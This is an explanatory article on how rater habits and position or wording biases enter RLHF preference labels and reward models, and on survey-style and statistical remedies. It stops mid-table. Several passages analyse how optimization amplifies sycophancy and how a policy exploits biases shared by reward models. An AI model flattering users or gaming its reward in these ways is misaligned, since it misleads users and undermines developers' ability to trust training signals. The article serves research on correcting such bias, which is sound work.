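# Debiasing preference labels and reward models: survey remedies and machine-learning methods compared

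## How rater habits get into a reward model

Developers of AI assistants improve their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. The developer collects many thousands of these labels, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then adjusts the assistant until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

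People's choices depend on more than quality. Survey researchers have known for decades that the order of the options and the wording of a question affect people's answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) applies several such effects to preference labels, including framing, order and fatigue. Raters may also favour answers that are long, neatly formatted or flattering. Debiasing means keeping such influences out of the labels, the reward model, or the conclusions a developer draws from the model's scores.

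### From one choice to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes an early rating interface at the AI company Anthropic. The rater talked with the model and chose between two possible replies on an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. The label is also relative, so if a user asks how long to boil an egg and both replies are wrong, one of them still wins.

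Preference datasets record little about the rater's situation. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), records in the datasets open to outside analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, often a time stamp, and only sometimes the rater's identity.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to choices:

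P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. For each label, training computes a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Both the chance of winning and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every answer's score changes neither.

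This kind of reward model scores each answer separately. Its input doesn't include where the answer appeared on the screen, how the rater's question was worded, or whether the rater was tired. Training can therefore fit the rater's choice only through the text of the prompt and the two answers, even when something else influenced the choice.

The developer then trains the policy, the language model that will talk to users, to produce answers with high scores. One common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes an output more likely when it scores above a learned estimate of the expected score, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Another, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), replaces the learned estimate with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A simpler alternative,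 best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged, generates N answers, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Many pipelines now replace the human rater with a model judge, a language model instructed to compare answers. Lambert reports that labels from model judges perform about as well as human ones in academic work, while leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Model judges have their own biases, so replacing human raters with them does not remove bias from the labels.

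### Why random error fades and a shared bias grows

In the egg example, both answers say nine minutes, and the only difference is that one opens with "Great question!" The developer considers them equally good. A dataset might contain 10,000 labels on pairs like this one.

If the raters' errors are independent and favour neither side, the friendly answer wins about 5,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, with a standard error of half a percentage point, and the fitted score gap is close to zero. When one answer is better, random errors shrink the score gap. For example, if raters would pick the better answer 70% of the time but one label in five records the opposite of what the rater meant, the observed rate drops to 62%. The score gap then falls from 0.85 to 0.49, so the better answer still scores higher.

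In experiments, this sort of noise does limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models reached an accuracy of 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of their training labels were random, and 0.757 when half were. When all the labels were random, accuracy was 0.532, about the same as guessing.

If a fifth of the labels come from raters who choose the friendly opening 65% of the time, and the other raters split evenly, the friendly answer wins 53% of all comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same values to illustrate a different hypothesis, that stressful working conditions affect raters' choices, but the arithmetic holds for any shared preference. A 53% win rate corresponds to a score gap of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting more labels does not remove this bias, and it makes the bias easier to learn. A 53% win rate could easily be chance in 100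 labels, but in 10,000 it is six standard errors from an even split, and the reward model can learn it reliably.

Optimization can turn a reward gap of 0.12 into a large change in how often a policy uses the friendly opening. If the drift penalty has strength λ, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The odds of the friendly answer against the plain one therefore rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ). With λ at 0.1, that factor is 3.3, and a policy that used the friendly opening half the time now uses it 77% of the time. With λ at 0.05, the share is 92%. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. If four candidate answers are otherwise equal and each has an even chance of opening with "Great question!", the winner will have that opening 94% of the time. Real candidates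 also differ in quality, which dilutes the effect.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light optimization makes a feature more common when, among the answers the starting model already gives, those with the feature score higher on average than those without it. The feature they study is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The difference in scores comes from the average log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the feature, so winning a simple majority of pairs is not enough to produce it. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and agreement becomes less common. The proofs assume unlimited labels and a perfect optimizer, so they give the direction of change but do not predict what will happen in any particular product.

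The same researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. This is good evidence that reward scores affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that rater habits affect the scores, because the experiment did not trace the scores back to the raters who supplied the labels. A reward model may also favour a false answer because it cannot detect the error.

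One common check, comparing reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data, would miss a bias that both halves share. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained two reward models this way and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. The comparison exposes quirks specific to one reward model, but when both models have learned the same bias, both scores rise as the policy exploits it.

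How much rater error is random remains an open question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters often share an employer, a region and working conditions. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the true correlation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent raters can also differ systematically from consistent ones. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The raters scored single prompts rather than choosing between answers, so these figures do not transfer directly to preference labels,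 but they make it risky to assume that careless labels cancel out.

### Errors made by the question, and features that raters like

A shared bias can have two quite different origins, and the choice of remedy turns on which one is at work.

The first is response bias, a systematic error that comes from how a question is asked or from the respondent's answering habits. Suppose a rater picks the left-hand answer 60% of the time when two answers seem equal. The reward model has no input for "left", so this habit can affect the scores only if position correlates with something in the text. If the labelling software always puts the longer answer on the left, longer answers win 60% of even contests, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of length, although no rater cares about length. If the software randomises the position, the longer answer wins 60% of the time on one side and 40%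 on the other, which averages to 50%. The rater's habit then adds only random error. Wording and layout work in much the same way, as does acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Because the cause lies in the question, a developer can vary the question while keeping the answers the same.

The other origin is a sincere liking for something the developer does not want to reward, such as length, heavy formatting or flattery. Swapping the two egg answers, rewording the instructions in neutral terms or redesigning the screen would not change the 53%, because "Great question!" is part of the answer itself. Randomizing the circumstances in which an answer appears cannot remove the effect of its contents. To deal with a liked feature, the developer has to ask raters to judge by a different standard, change the answers they compare, or remove the feature's influence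 later.

Correcting for a preference for long or flattering answers requires a judgment about what an assistant ought to do, unlike randomizing which side of the screen each answer appears on. Ghafouri and colleagues sort rater responses into four categories. They advise fixing the instrument or screening the raters when responses are measurement artifacts, which reflect a failure of the measuring process, but they would keep genuine preferences as a training signal. By that standard, a real taste for long answers is not an error, and a developer who removes it is overruling the raters. There can be good reasons to do so, for instance that padding wastes the reader's time or that flattery props up false beliefs, but somebody has to supply them.

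Raters' real preferences can be hard to separate from the effects of the labelling task. Ghafouri and colleagues' remaining categories are non-attitudes, where the rater has no view and answers anyway, and constructed preferences, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater in their data gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Kaufmann and colleagues cite another case, in which raters favoured assertive answers over factual ones because facts are hard to check without outside help. This probably reflects both a liking for assertiveness and a defect in the task, which gave raters no means of checking. A rater with access to a search engine might choose differently.

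A reward model can also give a feature more weight than its raters do. Longer answers are often more complete, so raters who care only about completeness will still choose long answers more often than short ones, and length becomes an easy way to predict the label. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that several such features are unevenly spread between the chosen and rejected answers in human preference data. On pairs built to isolate one feature at a time, the tested preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and better rating would not have prevented all of those disagreements.

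### Where a remedy can act

A developer can correct for rater habits when collecting labels, training the reward model, or interpreting its scores or the results of an evaluation.

Remedies from survey research belong at the collection stage, which is usually the best time to address response bias. If the label file doesn't record which answer was shown on the left, for example, no later calculation can recover its position. The drawback is the cost of collecting new labels, because a new procedure can't improve existing ones.

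During training the labels are fixed, but the developer can add or edit pairs of answers, or build a reward model that estimates quality and length separately. These methods suit features that are easy to define. Lambert observes that wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy. A program can count words, but deciding whether a compliment is deserved takes judgment, and the person or model judging may have the same weakness as the raters.

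The last option is to correct the reward model's scores without changing the model, for example by subtracting the part of a score that length alone predicts. Developers can similarly adjust comparisons between finished assistants by estimating which would have won if their answers had been equally long. These corrections take little effort and are easy to undo, but they correct only for features that someone thought to measure.

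Researchers often test whether a remedy at any of these points has worked with reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench. These measure how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in a fixed set of test pairs. The benchmarks are quick to run because they involve no policy training, but for the same reason a high score doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the reward model will be free of the bias.

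## Answer order: randomizing it and swapping positions

Survey researchers counter order effects by varying the order of the options, and developers can do the same when collecting preference labels. Model judges are also sensitive to order, often more so than people. However, a developer can show a model judge the same pair twice, once in each order, whereas a person might remember their first verdict.

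### Order effects in surveys

People reading a list of options tend to favor those near the top, a pattern known as a primacy effect. In the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey, interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. Respondents chose honesty 66% of the time when it was third on the card and 48% of the time when the list was reversed and it was eleventh.

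When people hear the options instead, they tend to choose the last one more often, which is a recency effect. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls between 1995 and 2000. Every question had two options, and about half of the respondents, chosen at random, heard them in each order. On average, the share of respondents choosing an option was 2.19 percentage points higher when it came last than when it came first. Most experiments showed no statistically significant effect, but 19.2% showed significant recency and only 1.8% showed significant primacy.

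Both patterns fit the theory that many respondents satisfice, or settle for an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Readers consider the top of the list first, while listeners have little time to think about each option before the interviewer reads out the next, so the last option stays in mind. The theory predicts larger effects when answering takes more effort, and Holbrook and colleagues found them. The shift was 1.9 points larger for options that were full sentences than for single words, and it grew with the number of questions a respondent had already answered. Respondents who had not finished high school shifted by 2.89 points on average, compared with 0.57 for those with some college education.

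Raters who compare pair after pair of answers, each several paragraphs long, have a harder task than most telephone survey respondents, which is a reason to expect order effects in preference labels. But raters can look back at either answer, so we can't infer from the survey results which position they would favor, or by how much.

The remedy is the same split-ballot design used in the experiments. A random half of the respondents gets the options in one order, and the other half gets them in reverse. Comparing the halves measures the order effect, and pooling them cancels it in the totals. Holbrook and colleagues advise survey organizations to rotate options routinely, and note that the vast majority do not. Rotating options does not address the order of the questions. It also does not correct individual answers, so the data still include respondents who chose the last option because it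 came last.

### Raters and model judges compared

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of human preference labels from Nvidia. Three to five raters compared the responses in most pairs, and the researchers averaged their judgments. The second response won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. The remaining tasks averaged out to no preference. Pairs in which the winner was only "slightly better" accounted for 3.7 of the 5.1 points.

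They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may favour whatever they read last. In the same dataset, raters scored each response separately for helpfulness before choosing between them, and the second response also scored higher more often (in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first). This is consistent with the second responses being better, but it doesn't rule out a recency effect, because a rater who scores two responses in sequence can favour the later one there too.

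A split ballot, in which half the raters for each pair see the responses in reverse order, would help distinguish a difference in quality from position bias. With several raters per pair, this adds no labelling cost. If quality explains the preference, raters would tend to choose the same response in both orders, whereas position bias would lead them to favour whichever response is in a given position.

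Model judges have had much larger biases. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google language models from 2023, by having each model judge pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary each time, on 18% of pairs. The middle model did so on 21% and the smallest on 56%.

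A judge that flipped a coin would choose the same position in both orders on half of the pairs, so these rates alone can't distinguish bias from indecision. The direction of the errors is more informative. When the largest model chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first 94% of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. Across all verdicts in both orders, the largest model favoured the first position by 16 percentage points, and the smaller ones favoured the second by 17 and 55 points. On the same measure, the Nvidia raters' tilt was 5 points, not all of which is necessarily due to position, and the Gallup respondents' was 2.

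Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a similar test on both people and models. Human raters chose the position they favoured more in both orders on 20% of pairs, against 32% for Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter language model. Choosing at random would give about 25%, so the human result is not evidence of a position bias. It doesn't rule one out either, because it omits how often people chose the other position in both orders. Among the 16 models in the study, GPT-4 chose the first answer in both orders on 17% of pairs and the last on 6%, while a small model called Baize chose the last on 95%.

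All of those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose makers have since released newer versions. Each pair contained the same answer with the same advertisement in two different places, and the judge could choose either version or call a tie. Swapping the order of the two versions led even the most stable judges to give inconsistent verdicts on about a quarter of the pairs.

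The result shows that order can still sway a capable judge when the answers are close. Close pairs are common in practice, since developers often compare several answers from one policy. The result doesn't show that the 2026 judges are worse than the largest PaLM 2 model, because two versions of one answer are much more alike than two separately written summaries, and the option of a tie adds another way to be inconsistent.

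### Separating content from order

A judge's verdict mixes an opinion about the answers with a habit about positions. Judging the pair in both orders makes it possible to separate them. Let s(A,B) be the judge's score when A comes first and B second, with a positive score favouring whichever answer is first. Then:

content part = ½[s(A,B) − s(B,A)]

order part = ½[s(A,B) + s(B,A)]

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the content part and leaves the order part unchanged, so the score is the order part plus the content part when A is first, and the order part minus the content part when B is first.

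Suppose the scores are log-odds, the same scale as differences between reward scores in the Bradley-Terry model. The judge rates A better by 0.4 and favours the first position by 1.0. With A first, the score is 1.4 in A's favour and A wins 80% of the time. With B first, the score is 0.6 in B's favour and A wins 35% of the time. Under random order, A's win rate is the average of the two, 58%. Without position bias, the judge would choose A 60% of the time.

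When the order is random, the better answer still wins more than half the time, but position bias, like other random error, moves its win rate toward 50%. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a score gap of 0.32 instead of 0.40, and the gap would shrink to 0.17 if the position bias were twice as strong. Detecting A's lead with the same confidence also takes about 60% more labels at a 58% win rate than at 60%.

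If the label file records which answer came first, a developer can recover the lost part of the gap without asking anyone twice. The Bradley-Terry model needs one extra term:

P(first answer wins) = sigmoid(r(first) − r(second) + δ)

Here δ is the advantage of being first. With enough labels in random order, fitting this formula to the example would give δ = 1.0 and a score gap of 0.4. Ai and colleagues include such a term, and another for ties, when they estimate which advertisement placements people prefer. The formula assumes that δ is the same for every rater and every pair. If half the raters favour the first answer and half the second, the estimate of δ will be near zero, but the noise from their position bias will remain.

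*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows that a test with a fixed answer order can be badly misleading. The first version of the paper described a small network that used a language model's internal activity as it processed two replies to predict which one a person had preferred. That version reported 95.2% accuracy, but the test had always put the preferred reply first. In a rerun, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. The network picked the first reply in both orders on 75.8% of pairs.

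Using the content part alone, the network agreed with the human choice on 64.7% of pairs. A test in random order would have given 57.1%, midway between 94.9% and 19.2%. The 7.6-point gap reflects the same pull toward an even split as in the worked example. It is large here because the order part of the score was on average 1.5 times the size of the content part.

Randomizing the order of the replies throughout training had not prevented the habit. The average order part still grew to 1.26 by the end of the second pass through the data, then almost vanished by the fourth. Over the five passes, accuracy on content rose only from 63.7% to 65.3%, while accuracy with the preferred reply always first rose from 83% to 95% and then fell to 63%. The first version had attributed that rise and fall to the learning-rate schedule.

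That version did check for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, and it found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after the swap. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this check could not have revealed the problem. Comparing accuracy in the two orders would have revealed it.

A model's design can also rule out an order effect. An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, so it has no order part. A model that reads both answers together can remove its order part by running in both orders and outputting only the content part. Kirin compared two small networks on the same data. The one that read both answers together was right on 65.6% of pairs, and the one that scored them separately was right on 64.9%, a difference too small to show that reading them together helps.

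### Combining two verdicts

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the cost of labelling, and the developer must still decide how to handle conflicting verdicts. The table applies the main options to the worked example, in which A is better by 0.40 and the judge favours the first position by 1.0. For the last two rows, the judge draws each verdict independently, and A wins with a probability of 80% when shown first and 35% when shown second.

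| Rule | Result | Score gap a reward model learns | Verdicts per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, random order | A wins 58% | 0.32 | 1 |
| Average the two probabilities | 58% for A | 0.32 | 2 |
| Average the two log-odds | 60% for A | 0.40 | 2 |
| Call conflicting verdicts a tie | A 28%, B 13%, tie 59% | 0.32, if a tie is half a win for each | 2 |
| Discard conflicting verdicts | A wins 69% of the pairs kept | 0.80 | 2, and 59% of pairs lost |

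Lee and colleagues have their judge answer "1" or "2", read off the probability it assigns to each, average the results from the two orders, and train the reward model on the resulting fraction. Every pair then yields a usable label, with less random noise than a single verdict. This fraction is still pulled toward an even split, because the judge's position bias distorts each probability before the averaging. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly the content part. Both methods need numerical probabilities, which a human rater who only picks a winner doesn't supply.

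Calling a tie works with plain verdicts, but it doesn't distinguish a judge that considers the answers equally good from one with a real preference that its position habit outweighs. The second case can be common. For Kirin's network, this rule would turn three-quarters of the pairs into ties, although the content part of the score picks the human favourite in about 60% of them. Standard reward-model training also doesn't handle ties, so the developer must either count each one as half a win for each answer or extend the Bradley-Terry model.

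Discarding pairs where the preferred answer changes after a swap gives the cleanest labels but loses the most data. Kirin's network chose the same answer in both orders on 24% of pairs. On those pairs it agreed with the human choice 79% of the time, compared with 64.7% over all pairs. The pairs that are kept are mostly easy ones, so the reward model is trained on few close calls.

The rule also exaggerates the judge's preferences. A pair is kept with A as the winner only if A wins in both orders, so A's odds against B are the product of its odds in each order. The effect of position cancels exactly in that product, but the effect of content counts twice, which is why the gap in the table is 0.80. This doubling applies to everything the judge likes about an answer, including features the developer would rather not reward. In the egg example, where the answers differ only in the opening "Great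 question!", a judge that picks the friendly version 53% of the time in either order will pick it in 56% of the pairs that are kept. A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every swap test, so the rule would remove none of its pairs.

The best rule depends partly on how the developer will use the verdicts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use a model judge for two kinds of training. For direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, they keep only the pairs on which the judge is consistent, and a developer can generate more pairs to replace the discarded ones. For reinforcement learning, where each new answer needs a reward immediately, they compare the answer with a reference answer in both orders and average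 the verdicts, so the reward is 1 for two wins, ½ for a split and 0 for two losses. They also shuffled the order of answers while training the judge, and report that this greatly reduced its position bias. They still query both orders after training, which is sensible given what happened to Kirin's network.

### Order effects when there is only one answer

A judge that scores one answer at a time cannot favour the first answer over the second, but it may still have to choose a score from a list, which also has an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied judges that read a single answer and a rubric listing five scores and what earns each. They tested six open-weight models on four datasets, using ten orderings of the list, arranged so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20%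 of the time.

The biases varied in both size and direction. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and the larger GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. Correcting every judge as if it favoured the top of the list would therefore make some judges more biased.

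The study then compared three ways of judging each answer ten times: in ten balanced orderings, in ten random orderings, or in the usual order every time. For six judges on two datasets, it measured the correlation between the judge's average score and human ratings. Balanced ordering beat the usual order in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never did detectably worse. The largest gains were mostly for judges with strong biases. On the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human ratings rose by 0.083, while the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B's rose by only 0.018. The researchers conclude that reordering improves agreement with people only when the judge is strongly biased, although even the gain of 0.018 was statistically detectable.

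Some of the improvement may come from averaging rather than balance. By default the judges ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so ten judgments in the same order would be nearly identical. Ten different orders produce partly different judgments of the same answer, and averaging them reduces error even if the judge has no preferred position. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones, with no detectable difference in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which fits this explanation.

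The order of the score options also matters for best-of-N. Reordering them changed which candidate ranked first on 15 to 41% of prompts, even where the average correlation with human ratings hardly changed. Protecting against this doesn't require all ten orderings. Among the judges that benefited, using three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement from using ten, and using five gave about 85%.

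## Balanced wording and reverse-keyed items

Survey researchers counter acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, by asking about the same thing twice with opposite wordings, so that the habit raises one score and lowers the other. They then average the two scores. This remedy resembles position swapping, but a rater choosing between two answers has no statement to agree with, so in preference data it applies mainly to ratings of single answers and to yes/no checklists, which developers often give to model judges.

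### How a balanced scale cancels agreement

Suppose a rater responds to statements about an assistant on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The rater's true opinion of its clarity is 4, but a habit of agreeing adds 0.5 to every response. The regular item, "The answers are clear", gets 4.5. The reverse-keyed item, "The answers are confusing", would get 2 without this habit but gets 2.5. The researcher rescores the reversed item by subtracting it from 6, which gives 3.5. The two scores average 4, which matches the rater's true opinion.

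With a true opinion T and an agreement habit b, the general version is:

regular item = T + b

reversed item after rescoring = 6 − [(6 − T) + b] = T − b

A questionnaire with equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items is called a balanced scale. The average of the same two responses before rescoring is 3 + b, so it also measures the habit of agreeing. In the example it is 3.5, half a point above the middle of the scale. A balanced scale corrects each person's score, unlike rotating the order of options, which cancels a bias only in the totals.

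The habit cancels out only if it shifts both items equally and the items are true opposites, so that anyone who belongs at 4 on "clear" belongs at 2 on "confusing". If the habit adds 0.5 to the regular item but only 0.1 to the reversed one, the average is 4.2 instead of 4. In general, the remaining error is half the difference between the two shifts. The shifts can differ at the ends of the scale, since a rater whose true opinion is 5 has no room to agree more strongly.

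### A balanced questionnaire with an outside check

In *True or False?*, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019) tested the remedy on 12,987 pupils from 425 public schools in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The pupils rated themselves on five social and emotional skills, such as self-management and openness. The questionnaire contained 54 pairs of opposite items, such as one about never losing concentration and one about getting distracted easily. The researchers also had each pupil's scores on state language and mathematics tests.

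Pupils as a group hardly leaned toward agreement, with an average response before rescoring of 2.92, close to the midpoint of 3. But individual pupils differed, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and those differences distorted the results. A pupil who agrees with everything gets a high skill score from the regular items and a low one from the reversed items. Pupils who tended to agree also did slightly worse on the tests. Scales made only of regular items therefore correlated just 0.08 on average with language scores, compared with 0.21 for scales made only of reversed items.

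The researchers then subtracted each pupil's average response from all of that pupil's answers. Both correlations became 0.17, and the correlations for mathematics, which had been 0.08 and 0.17, both became 0.15. The correlation between the regular and reversed halves of the same skill rose from 0.26 to 0.70. A statistical search for the five intended skills had clearly recovered only three from the raw answers, but it recovered all five from the corrected ones. The test results are the most persuasive evidence because the correction did not use them.

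Internal consistency, a common measure of scale quality based on how closely the items agree with one another, fell after the correction. It averaged 0.75 for the regular scales and 0.77 for the reversed ones before the correction, and 0.66 for both afterwards. Acquiescence makes responses to items worded in the same direction rise and fall together, which can be mistaken for reliability. A developer who chose rating items by their consistency alone would tend to keep the biased ones.

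Subtracting each pupil's habit of agreeing does not change the total on a fully balanced scale, because it lowers scores on the regular items and, after rescoring, raises scores on the reversed ones by the same amount. The study's averages imply that such a total would correlate with language scores at about 0.18, with or without the correction. The correction is useful for analysing single items or one half of a scale.

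Paid raters may have less acquiescence to correct. Primi and colleagues cite earlier research that found individual differences in acquiescence fell by about half between the ages of 10 and 20. They also cite evidence that people acquiesce more when they find a statement hard to understand, which could easily happen to adults rating technical answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect in surveys.

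### Misread items and imperfect opposites

Schriesheim and Hill (1981), in *Controlling Acquiescence Response Bias by Item Reversals*, could check responses against known correct answers, which was not possible in the Brazilian study. They wrote a description of a fictitious manager, using items from an established leadership questionnaire, and gave it to 150 business undergraduates. The students then completed a 20-item questionnaire about the manager. Some got only positively worded items, some only negatively worded ones, and some a mixture. Accuracy differed significantly between the versions, and they concluded that reversing items to control acquiescence may make responses less accurate.

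Raters who overlook the "not" in a reverse-keyed item and give it the same score as the regular item end up at the midpoint, whatever they think. If the rater from the earlier example does this with "The answers are not clear" and gives it 4.5, rescoring turns that into 1.5, and the average of the two items is 3. If one rater in ten makes this mistake and everyone's true opinion is 4, the group average falls to 3.9. This is still more accurate than the 4.5 that would result from leaving the agreement habit uncorrected. However, the score of a rater who misread the item is off by a full point, instead of the half point it would have been off without the correction.

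In *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, Weijters and Baumgartner (2012) reviewed the evidence and recommended that researchers keep using reversed items, but cautiously. These items control acquiescence, interrupt careless responding, and cover more of what the scale is meant to measure. A later review, *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), groups the usual explanations for inconsistent responses into three. Respondents may miss a negation through inattention, notice it but get confused while working out which response matches their view, or not regard the reversed word as the opposite of the original.

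Using an antonym instead of a negation helps with the first two problems, and Primi and colleagues recommend it. They selected their opposite pairs from a pool of more than 500 items over three studies, whereas Schriesheim and Hill tested negatively worded items. This difference in wording may partly explain why reversal helped in Brazil and hurt in the manager experiment, although one study measured correlations across people and the other measured the accuracy of each response.

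Antonyms are more prone to the third problem. The 2025 review describes a survey in which people of average height disagreed with both "I am tall" and "I am short", which is logical. If someone gives each item a 2, the rescored values are 2 and 4, and their average is 3, which is right. But the average before rescoring is 2, so a researcher using it to measure acquiescence would conclude that this person habitually disagrees. If the items were "I am not tall" and "I am not short", the same person would agree with both and appear to agree habitually.

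The review argues more broadly that researchers have been too quick to treat inconsistent scores as respondents' mistakes, when the fault may lie in the assumption that the two items are exact opposites. It presents many of its proposed linguistic effects as hypotheses that still need testing, but the height example is enough to establish the point. The same problem can affect ratings of AI answers, because many answers are neither clear nor confusing and a rater can reasonably reject both descriptions. The average of a balanced pair can still be usable when this happens, but an estimate of the rater's agreement habit may not be.

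The main alternative to reverse-keyed items is to stop asking for agreement. Braun describes avoiding yes/no and agree/disagree questions as a guideline for good survey design, and contrasts "Is the weather good?" with "Is the weather good or bad?" For an assistant's answer, the equivalent is "How clear is this answer?", with options from "very confusing" to "very clear". The rater has no statement to agree with and no negation to misread, and one item replaces two. However, the order of the options can still introduce a bias, and the developer can no longer use the data to measure each rater's tendency to agree. For most labelling tasks this still seems better, because the developer controls the wording and a second item for every quality would double the number of questions.

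### Asking which answer is worse

"Which answer is better?" already offers both alternatives by name. Its closest reverse-keyed equivalent is "Which answer is worse?", and asking both questions would cancel a rater's habit of favouring one position. Suppose that, on the log-odds scale, a rater prefers answer A by r and favours whichever answer comes first by δ. When A is first, the log-odds of choosing it are r + δ for "better" and −r + δ for "worse". Reversing the sign of the second gives r − δ, and the average of the two scores is r. Swapping the answers' positions gives the same result without assuming that "better" and "worse" are exact opposites.

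Psychologists disagree about that assumption. In 1993 Shafir reported that people sometimes both choose and reject the same option when it has more good features and more bad features than a plainer alternative. The proposed explanation is that people give more weight to merits when choosing and to faults when rejecting. Raters might treat an answer with both a brilliant explanation and an obvious blunder the same way. If 60% of raters picked it as the better answer and 55% of another group picked it as the worse one, the second result would count as only 45% in its favour.

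Attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, reran all eight of Shafir's scenarios and reproduced the effect in only two. According to *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, the 2018 Many Labs 2 project found a small effect in the opposite direction. But Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later*, argued that several of the original features no longer seemed good or bad in the way they had in 1993. With updated features, they reproduced the original findings in full. This defence is reasonable, but it means the effect depends on carefully chosen features, and nobody chooses the features of ordinary chatbot answers that way.

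Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people labelling answers for a reward model express different preferences when asked for the worse answer instead of the better one. A developer could easily run one by asking a random half of the raters for the worse answer and comparing the two groups' win rates.

For language models, *Aligning with Logic* (2024) defines a direct test called negation invariance. It measures how often a model reverses its choice when asked which answer is worse instead of which is better, with 1 as a perfect score. A model choosing at random would score about 0.5, and one that always picked the first answer would score 0, because it would give the same answer to both questions. A low score can therefore come from position bias or from trouble with negation.

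Best-worst scaling asks both questions at once. The rater sees several items, typically four, and names the best and the worst. With four items, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, all but the one between the middle two. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) found the method more reliable than ordinary ratings for judging how positive or negative words and phrases were, especially with about five annotations per item or fewer. The method treats best and worst as two ends of one scale, so an answer with both striking merits and striking faults could cause trouble here too.

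### Screen layout and the wording of prompts

The screen layout of a labelling task can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and every tweet received three labels of each type in every layout.

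| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
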